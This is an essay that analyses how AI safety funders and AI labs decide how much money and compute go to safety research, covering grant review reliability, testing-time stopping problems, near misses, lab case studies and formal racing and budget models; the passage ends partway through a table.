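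At least 699 applications failed at the first stage and only 41 at the second, so about 94% of the rejections came before the outside experts' detailed review. A quick first stage makes sense because reading 800 full proposals would have taken a very long time. But an unusual idea that needs a long explanation is most likely to fail at that stage, and it then never gets a detailed review. The help with plans probably reduced the advantage of applicants who already knew how to write a grant proposal.

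An open call also limits attention to the topics its organisers thought to list. Coefficient Giving's staff can look for projects nobody has proposed, so the two approaches miss different opportunities.

### Grants of compute

Some researchers need chips more than money. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offers free compute because many researchers outside industry can't afford to run large models. Its *Compute Cluster* describes 256 Nvidia A100 chips, while its technical documentation, *CAIS Compute Cluster*, lists 80. Running 80 chips all year provides about 700,000 chip-hours, worth $1.4 million at $2 an hour. That is tiny by a lab's standards but could support many academic experiments.

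The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* excludes any work that improves general capabilities, even if the improvement also makes AI safer. Researchers who already have access to the compute must also get staff approval for each new project. These rules keep the compute on safety work, but they take some staff time and somewhat limit researchers' freedom to change direction.

Limited resources affect whom funders select. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* announced a pause in applications and said that limited capacity made the scheme primarily for professors, though others could apply. Selecting by seniority is quick, but it works poorly if the best ideas come from students. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers applicants any combination of money, compute and office space, and gives priority to people who will work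 in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. A funder that offered only compute would tend to favour large experiments over work such as reading transcripts, regardless of which was more valuable.

### Do safety experts agree about good proposals?

All these methods rely on people who can tell a good safety proposal from a poor one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree on which proposals are good and whether AI models can predict their preferences.

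One study developed 45 research questions from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the results. Four of them scored each proposal independently from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, revise their scores and rate their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

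Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They used no proposal in more than ten pairs. For each of the 92 remaining pairs, they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

To estimate how often other experts would agree with the labels, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with her. For each proposal in a pair, they picked one of those researchers' scores at random, then checked which proposal scored higher. The result matched the label 77% of the time, excluding ties. They also report 83% from a more common method, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, but it covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

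The 77% agreement rate therefore applies to cases that somebody found clear. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't help, as overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, but these made up only about 18% of the comparisons, and a funder has to decide the other cases too. Similarly, discussion at the NIH increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel but not between panels.

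How often judges agree is also different from how often they are right. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two equally accurate judges make independent mistakes. They will agree 77% of the time if each is right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77), and 53% of the time if each is right about 62% of the time.

Some of the disagreement would be easy to prevent. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and another 6% because both found it confusing. More careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on other models, or the 21% that came from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. A language model sorted the disagreements into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

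A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The criticism is fair, and a grantmaker who spends weeks on a project may be more reliable. She also knows who is applying, which the researchers didn't. Knowing this could help her predict whether the project will succeed, or make her too generous to applicants with good reputations.

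The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Models that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test this small. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all had guessed independently, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that at least one would reach 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence of real skill. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers, partly because Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions. For now, these results give funders little reason to delegate such choices to AI models.

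### No record of what the scores predict

None of these funders appears to have published a long record that links its evaluations to what the projects achieved. Li and Agha could test NIH scores on decades of grants, but the Alignment Project has only just funded its first 60 projects, and most of Coefficient Giving's money for AI safety is very recent. SFF publishes the amounts it recommends, but these also depend on how much other money a group has and whom Tallinn trusts, so they are a poor substitute for the recommenders' original estimates.

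Even a complete record would take years to become useful. If a funder's scores explain 1% of the variation in results, as Fang and colleagues found for the better NIH grants, the funder would need about 780 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. At the *AI safety funder bulletin*'s counts for 2025, making that many grants would take Coefficient Giving about three and a half years and SFF almost nine, plus the time the projects need to produce results. If the scores predict results much better, a few dozen grants might be enough.

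The funders would also have to decide what counts as success. Citations are easy to count, but a widely cited paper may do nothing to make AI safer. Rejected projects are even harder to assess. A funder can learn what it missed only if somebody else pays for them, which is less likely when one organisation provides more than half of the money.

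## Do these findings apply to safety evaluation inside AI labs?

Grant panels and AI labs both divide limited resources among research projects, but a panel judges other people's proposals a few times a year, while a lab mostly judges its own work and can revise its decisions the following week. Some effects found in panels should therefore be weaker in labs, and others stronger. This table's entries for labs are partly inference, since no leading lab has published its procedure.

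| | Grant panel | AI lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Outside scientists with little stake in the project | Executives and research leads, who may have helped build the model |
| How often | A few times a year | Continually for compute, once per model for a release |
| How fast feedback comes | Years | Days for capability, perhaps never for an accident that safety work prevents |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the funder, which wastes its money | Partly the company, but largely the public |
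| Whether rivals respond | Rarely | Yes, often within months |
| Whether the budget is divisible | Mostly yes or no for each project | Yes for compute, but a release is yes or no |

### What changes between a panel and a lab

Disagreement between reviewers should matter less for routine compute requests, because random errors in many small decisions partly cancel. Suppose a lab handles 100 requests that should each get 100 chips. If random error typically adds or removes 20 chips per request, the total will be off by about 200 chips, or 2%. A bias that removes 20 chips from every request would leave the total 2,000 chips short, or 20%. But the decision to release a model is a single one, so random error matters as much there as it does to a grant applicant.

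The penalty for novel proposals is probably weaker in labs and could even reverse. A panel has to judge a strange idea on paper, whereas a lab can test it on a small model within days and stands to profit if it works. Quick testing helps less with unfamiliar *dangers*, since nobody may know which experiment would reveal them. The difficulty of changing topic also applies much more to a lab's researchers than to its chips, which can switch projects overnight.

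Partition dependence should be somewhat stronger in labs, because dividing a pool of compute leaves more room for it than voting yes or no on each project. The order of the agenda should matter less, unless a lab decides many requests in one long meeting. The preference for measurable work is probably stronger, because capability teams get feedback much sooner than safety teams.

Motivated reasoning should be stronger too, at least where the people judging a model also built it. Safety teams may have the opposite motive, since finding a danger justifies their work. Escalation of commitment probably matters less than in drug companies. A lab can usually delay and repair a faulty model, so it rarely has to choose between releasing it and writing off the whole investment.

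The effect of competition is the hardest to predict. Unlike a grant panel, a lab has rivals that react to what it does, which should strengthen the finding that competition makes people hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an opposite effect, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

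That could reverse competition's effect on practices that outsiders can see. But this is Amodei's own account, and he doesn't say how often it has happened. It would also do little to raise the share of compute that goes to safety, because job candidates can't compare labs on a figure that most don't publish.

### When has a model been tested enough?

No amount of testing proves that a model is safe, so a lab has to decide when to stop. Economists and statisticians call this a *stopping problem*. One more week of testing is worth its cost if

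p × q × H > c

where p is the chance that the model has a serious fault nobody has found, q is the chance that a week of tests would find the fault if it exists, H is the harm it would cause after release, and c is the cost of a week's delay.

Suppose p is 10%, q is 30%, H is $1 billion, c is $20 million, and the lab can repair any fault it finds at no cost. Each week of evaluation that finds no fault makes it less likely that one exists, so the next week is worth less.

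| Clean weeks so far | Chance of a fault | Value of another week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | $30 million |
| 1 | 7.2% | $21.6 million |
| 2 | 5.2% | $15.5 million |

The lab should test for two weeks and then release the model, even though there is still a 5.2% chance of a fault. If a lab's incentives lead it to count only half the harm as its own cost, it values the first week of testing at $15 million and won't test at all.

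Misjudging how long earlier work will take can also shorten testing. Testing usually comes last, so if the release date is fixed, every earlier delay leaves less time for it. If a lab plans ten weeks of training and two of testing, and training takes 20% longer, no time is left for tests. In the example, keeping the date would be a mistake, because two weeks of testing would prevent $51 million of harm on average and cost about $39 million. Keeping the date might not be a mistake if the lab had promised the model to a customer and would lose a lot of money by delivering it late.

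People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take (the *planning fallacy*), so overruns like this are probably common. Optimism about the tests may be worse. Suppose the team believes that a week of tests has a 90% chance of finding a fault if there is one, when the true chance is 30%. After one clean week, the team will stop testing because it thinks the chance of a fault is down to 1.1%, although the real chance is 7.2%.

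Earlier releases can also mislead. If a lab is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% chance of disaster at each release, or careless, with a 10% chance, the risk at its first release is 5.5%. Five releases without a disaster justify a little more trust, but the risk at the sixth is still 4.4%. They are not enough to conclude that the risk is close to 1%, and they are even weaker evidence about the sixth model if it is much more capable than the others.

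### Near misses

Some of those quiet releases may have been lucky. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission that succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

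In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on past failures, but only one group also read about near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option. They argue that a near miss feels like a success, so people feel safer even when the risk they would calculate is the same.

A little extra confidence would be reasonable, since each mission that survives is some evidence of a lower failure rate. The increase should be small when people already have good data. If 10 of 100 earlier missions failed, three more that survived would lower the estimated failure rate only from 10% to 9.7%.

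A mission that nearly failed can also be a reason for more caution. Suppose a careful lab has a near miss in 2% of its releases and a careless one in 20%. If the lab from the last example has a near miss at its first release, it is probably careless, and the estimated risk at its next release rises from 5.5% to 9.2%. Someone who counts the near miss as an ordinary success will instead lower the estimate to 5.3%.

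Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their insurance lapse. But *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions if they see it as a disaster that almost happened.

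AI companies treated the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as the second kind, at least in public. OpenAI slowed some of its training the following month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and urged every leading company to act as though it had happened to them. This response is the opposite of what the basic near-miss effect predicts. However, the incident was unusually public and had a victim outside the company. A fault that a tester happens to notice the night before a release gets no publicity, and a lab might easily record it as proof that its tests work.

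### OpenAI's missing 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. Ten months later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never received that compute, according to people familiar with its work. Quartz adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its budget never came close to 20%.

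By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reports. He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media that the company had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it.

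The promise was ambiguous. It could have meant a fifth of those chips from the first day, or a total that OpenAI could deliver mostly in the last year. On the second reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken the promise ten months into the four years. But if OpenAI had planned to deliver late in that period, it would have had little reason to close the team, so the first, more obvious reading is probably right.

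If incentives explain what happened, OpenAI's leaders knew what harm the refusals would do and preferred to use the chips for products. A public promise attracts recruits and goodwill immediately, but the company doesn't have to give up the chips until later. In that case, refusals should have been most common when customers or large training runs needed the same chips. If the leaders sincerely thought the team's experiments weren't worth the compute, we would expect them to have refused weak requests and approved strong ones, whatever else needed the chips. If the company had instead overestimated how many chips it would have, every team, including the capability teams, would have received much less than it expected.

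Researchers could distinguish these explanations fairly well with a log of every team's requests for chips, if it gave the date and size of each request, the decision and the reason for it. They could then compare safety and capability requests of similar size from the same week. Without the capability requests, a long list of refusals to the safety team would prove little, because capability teams also want more chips and may be refused just as often.

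### Days instead of months

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

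The company's reply could be right. In the stopping problem above, suppose automation raises the chance that a week of tests finds a fault from 30% to 90%. The lab should then stop after one week instead of two, and the chance of a remaining fault would still fall from 5.2% to 1.1%. But if the lab believes its tests have improved that much when they haven't improved at all, stopping after one week leaves a 7.2% chance of a fault, and everyone involved will feel just as confident. The GPT-4 tester's account is a reason to doubt that automation would help this much, since people may not have known how to write an automatic test for a capability that took them two months to discover.

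If competition determined the length of OpenAI's testing, testing would get shorter when a rival was about to release something and longer when none was. If the cause was sincere confidence in automation, testing time would fall once, when the new tools arrived, and stay down regardless of rivals. If the cause was a planning error, OpenAI would repeatedly have scheduled more testing than it carried out, because earlier stages overran.

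The most useful record would therefore list the tests planned and completed for each model, with dates, alongside rivals' release dates. OpenAI could check whether the shorter tests were good enough by continuing the longer ones on a few models after release and counting the problems it had missed. If six more months of testing found nothing important, the critics' case would be much weaker.

### A survey of sixteen people

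In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had already passed most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule much out. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

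The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" couldn't show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then stated in its report that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting a missing response as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and wrote a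 second version of its review on that assumption.

Following up only the worrying answers can bias a result even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose one answer in five is a misunderstanding, whether the answer is worrying or reassuring. Checking the five worrying answers would correct about one mistake, while about two would remain among the 11 reassuring answers that nobody checked. Kunda's chemist did something similar by examining the bad study much more closely than the good one.

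METR also thought the survey's framing might nudge people towards reassuring answers. Its title named the risk level in question, and the questions in its main table were about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". But METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their minds, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because months of public use and METR's own tests gave no sign that the model could do what the report ruled out. Anthropic let METR publish all this without redactions, though it could have blocked the review.

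Staff who know that a high estimate would bring expensive new safeguards have an incentive to give a low one. Their estimates should rise in an anonymous survey with no stated purpose, while staff who sincerely think the model is weak would give low estimates in both surveys. Misjudgement is harder to predict here, because errors could go either way. The framing might lead people to underrate the model, but experienced software developers in METR's 2025 trial overrated AI, thinking it had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

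Anthropic could separate these explanations by randomly giving staff either the original survey or a neutral one, and letting them write any percentage. The original answers and the follow-up messages would help too. The company could also check the forecasts three months later, but if a model clearly failed to replace a researcher, you couldn't tell from that one result whether 1% or 40% was the better estimate. You would need a few dozen forecasts about different models to judge that.

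### Speeding up while asking to slow down

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and thought that much of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

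The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR's data also ended in October and mostly cover the months before Amodei's essay, so they can't show that Anthropic ignored his advice.

In the AI race experiment, slowing down alone left a player worst off. With those payoffs, we would expect people to urge everyone to slow down while going faster themselves, though this may look hypocritical. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic similarly says it would slow or pause only if rival labs verifiably did the same, because stopping alone would only change who leads.

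Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is a reasonable argument. The 14-day wait is less impressive, since Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. If a lab produced a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up 8% of the cycle and a 90-day wait about half.

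A separate question is whether Anthropic judged its own speed correctly. Its rules set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

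So the public statement was defensible, but its imprecision was convenient. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its stock market filing in the autumn, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

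Self-deception explains this poorly, because Anthropic had privately written down the awkward possibility. An incentive to sound reassuring explains it better. An honest mistake is also plausible, since people with no stake in the company made a bigger one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic also doesn't always play down its progress. Its *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

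Dated drafts of the August report would show whether somebody softened the estimate, and who. The best evidence about the slowdown itself would be the company's plans for those six weeks. If competition keeps Anthropic from delaying longer, its delays should grow when rivals also slow down. If it sincerely believes that safety work needs more time, the chips freed by the delay should go to alignment and security. If it had misjudged its schedule and would have been late anyway, its internal plans would have shown a January start before anyone mentioned safety.

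### The case that current safety shares are reasonable

None of these cases shows that labs spend too little on safety. Whether a safety share of 6% is too low depends on what the next unit of compute would achieve in safety work compared with capability work. Suppose moving one more percent of research compute to safety would cost $50 million in lost progress. If the move would prevent $30 million of expected harm, 6% is already slightly too high. If it would prevent $200 million, 6% is much too low. Nobody has published a credible estimate of the harm prevented or the progress lost.

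Several arguments favour the lower figure. Safety research often needs little compute, as Anthropic points out. A safety team short of good ideas gains little from extra chips. Capability work also produces the models that safety researchers study. Amodei argues in his September essay that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He adds in his second essay that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against badly built AI.

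Outside evaluators have also broadly agreed with the labs about how dangerous current models are. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning twice in 2026 but agreed both times that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low. If the risk was low, a short test and a modest budget may have been proportionate.

This is a serious case, and people who assume that a low share must reflect greed or denial tend not to engage with it. But most safety research is meant for future models, so the low risk from present ones is a weak reason to keep the share low. Also, if AI has doubled the pace of capability work but not of safety work, the same share produces half as much safety research for each step forward in capability. METR found the speed-up in tasks with clear answers, and much safety work doesn't have clear answers.

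People also disagree about how much safety work is left to do. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that Anthropic's steps don't go nearly far enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Without either being biased, someone who agrees with Lifland will find almost any current share of resources for safety too low, and someone more optimistic than Amodei may find the same share generous.

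### How well each finding applies

Each grade reflects both the quality of the original evidence and how closely the study's setting resembles an AI lab. None is higher than "fairly well" because no study has yet tested any of these effects on real decisions inside an AI company.

| Finding | How well it applies to labs | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition makes people hurry | Fairly well | Labs describe the pressure themselves, though rivals may also copy visible safety practices |
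| People go easy on evidence for their own projects | Fairly well | Builders help judge their own models, and Anthropic rechecked only the worrying survey answers |
| Measurable work attracts attention | Fairly well | Capability scores arrive in days, but the evidence comes from other kinds of work |
| Reviewers disagree | Fairly well for releases, poorly for routine compute | Errors cancel across many small decisions but not within one large one |
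| Near misses feel like successes | Partly | NASA staff showed the effect, but labs responded to a public incident with more caution |
| Budgets drift towards an even split | Partly | Labs do divide a pool, but a share of 6% is far from even |
| Changing topic is expensive | Partly | True of researchers, hardly true of chips |
| People keep funding failing projects | Poorly | A lab can usually delay and repair a model |
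| The order of the agenda changes decisions | Poorly | Labs probably decide few requests in long meetings |
| Reviewers mark down novel ideas | Poorly, and it may reverse | Labs can test a strange idea cheaply and profit from it |

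## How can psychology be added to a model of the safety share?

If an AI lab's leaders think a danger is half as likely as it is, the lab's safety share might fall by one percentage point or by ten. Experiments on bias can't show which, because the answer also depends on what safety work costs the lab and how much it achieves. A formal model puts these factors into one equation, so researchers can change a single factor and calculate the effect. Several such models exist, though most leave out errors of judgement.

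### Models of racing labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival.

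Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × enmity. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces a higher chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (enmity × n)

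or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity is only 0.5, they take every precaution and the chance falls to zero.

Disaster is more likely in this race when teams know their capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it stays at 67% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, as does a leader who can see a rival close behind.

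Enmity is a psychological factor, but it is a preference rather than an error of judgment. Two teams that would hate to see each other win can take a grave risk even when both estimate it correctly.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the larger the share each puts into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI is worth less than nothing to them on average.

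Suppose the first AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise earns its developer 15. Coming first is then worth −8 on average (80% of 15 minus 20% of 100), but coming second is worth −20. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that firms race because other firms are racing. In this model, an executive could warn about catastrophe while building AGI without being insincere or deceiving herself.

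The models differ on what makes a race dangerous. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger appears with the second competitor, and further competitors make everyone *less* reckless. The most reckless player alone determines whether a given level of activity is an equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by being the only one to change course. Polborn's players differ in how much they value winning. If this second result also holds when players differ in how they judge the risk, one overconfident lab could matter more than the average opinion in the industry.

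The models also disagree about whether firms are safer when they know each other's capabilities. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the firms are level, both pause if capability is only a little ahead of safety, but race if it is far ahead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan notes that hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was safer. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, whereas firms that can watch each other can respond when one speeds up.

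A slow lab also isn't necessarily careful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay its product to learn from a rival's experience for free.

### Splitting compute three ways

Gan's model of a single lab also includes the compute used to serve customers. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the lab uses 50% of its compute for capability research (x), 5% for safety research (s) and 45% for customers (i).

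| Equation | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| x + s + i = 1 | Each unit of compute has exactly one use |
| Growth of F = φ × √(xK) | Capability F grows faster with more research compute (K is all the lab's compute) and with better models to help do the research (φ) |
| Growth of S = σ × (½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%)) | Safety knowledge S grows at the rate σ when safety gets 5% of compute, and half of that learning needs no dedicated compute |
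| Hazard = (state risk + step risk × growth of F) × exp(−S) | Danger comes from having a capable model in use (state risk) and from training a stronger one (step risk), and knowledge reduces both |
| P = 1 − exp(−H) | P is the chance of catastrophe, and H is the hazard added up over the whole period |

Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Halving the capability share delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, partly because the lab's compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more compute at each stage.

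Gan then asks how a regulator should obtain compute for more safety research. If customers may lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the period, compute taken from them can raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%. That cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early cuts it to 51%, because early knowledge protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less value when compute is taken from them early.

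When the period ends, capability research no longer needs its half of the compute. Whether customers or capability research should give up compute before then depends on how much of that half customers will be able to use. If they can use all of it, any delay hurts them a lot, so taking compute from them now does less harm than slowing capability research. If they can use none of it, delay hurts them little, and slowing capability research does less harm. The answer changes when customers' share after the period is 63.5%.

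The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute. Anthropic's stock market filing suggests that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. By that figure, the compute should come from capability research, though Gan points out that the 73% also includes free users and internal use.

The probabilities in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) are assumptions. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that a safety regime could cut that figure to 40%. If the starting chance is 25% instead, the best customer-funded plan reduces it to 14%, and the answer about who should pay stays the same. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month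 of safety research removes.

The lab in this model has no aims of its own and carries out the regulator's plan. The model can therefore help show what a safety share ought to be, but not why a real lab chose its current share.

### A developer who is too optimistic

Beliefs matter much more in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a revised version of a 2023 paper. A developer deciding whether to release an AI product may honestly expect less harm than the rest of society does. It releases the product if its revenue exceeds the harm it expects to suffer itself.

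Suppose the product would earn the developer $50 million, and society expects it to do $100 million of harm. The developer expects only $20 million of harm and would bear a tenth of it, so it expects a cost of $2 million and releases the product. A law that makes the developer pay for all the harm would raise its expected cost to $20 million, and it would still release the product. The same law would prevent the release if the developer shared society's estimate of the harm.

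A regulator who knew what developers believed could adjust a tax to make up for their optimism. But beliefs are private, and the adjustment would be smaller for pessimists, so every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that regulators should control testing and release directly. In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient alone, so the best policy depends heavily on the details of the model.

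Limited liability adds a second problem, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $100 trillion of damage, liability can make it count at most 1% of the harm. A catastrophe could easily cause that much harm. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. That could justify spending 5% of output a year for two decades to reduce the risk, if the spending were effective enough.

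### A small model with room for misjudgement

The same distinction between what a developer believes and what it would have to pay for can be applied to a research budget. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. A lab chooses the share s of its research compute that goes to safety, and tries to minimise

c·s + b·e·p·D·exp(−k·s)

The first term is what the lab gives up by moving compute from capability to safety, where c is what it would give up by moving all of it. The second term is the harm the lab expects. Without safety work, an accident that does harm D has probability p. The productivity of safety work, k, determines how quickly the risk falls as s rises.

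The two remaining factors describe the decision-maker. The *perceived-risk factor*, b, is the risk she perceives divided by the actual risk, so b = 0.5 means that she thinks the risk is half its actual size. The *internalised share of harm*, e, is the fraction of the harm that she counts as the lab's own, whether because of liability, damage to its reputation or concern for other people.

A little more safety work is worth its cost as long as it reduces the expected harm by more than c. The reduction per unit of s is k·b·e·p·D·exp(−k·s), so the lab stops when

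k·b·e·p·D·exp(−k·s) = c

which gives

s = (1/k) × ln(k·b·e·p·D ÷ c)

If this is negative, even the first chip is worth more in capability work, and the lab chooses zero.

Suppose p is 3%, D is $10 billion and c is $1 billion, so p·D/c = 0.3. Suppose also that k = 10, so each additional 7 percentage points of compute given to safety halves the remaining risk. This value of k is more optimistic than Gan's scenario, in which raising the safety share from 5% to 10% throughout the period cuts the hazard at the end of the period by about 27%. Here the same increase would cut the risk by 39%.

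A lab that judges the risk correctly and counts all the harm chooses s = ln(3) ÷ 10, or 11%. Halving either b or e lowers s to ln(1.5) ÷ 10, or about 4%. If both are halved, the lab spends nothing on safety.

### Five labs with the same safety share

A safety share of 4% has other possible explanations, because the lab's costs and the productivity of safety work also affect it.

| Lab | What differs | Safety share | Remaining risk |
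| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | Nothing | 11% | 1% |
| Misjudges | Perceives half the risk (b = 0.5) | 4% | 2% |
| Shifts the harm | Counts half the harm (e = 0.5) | 4% | 2% |
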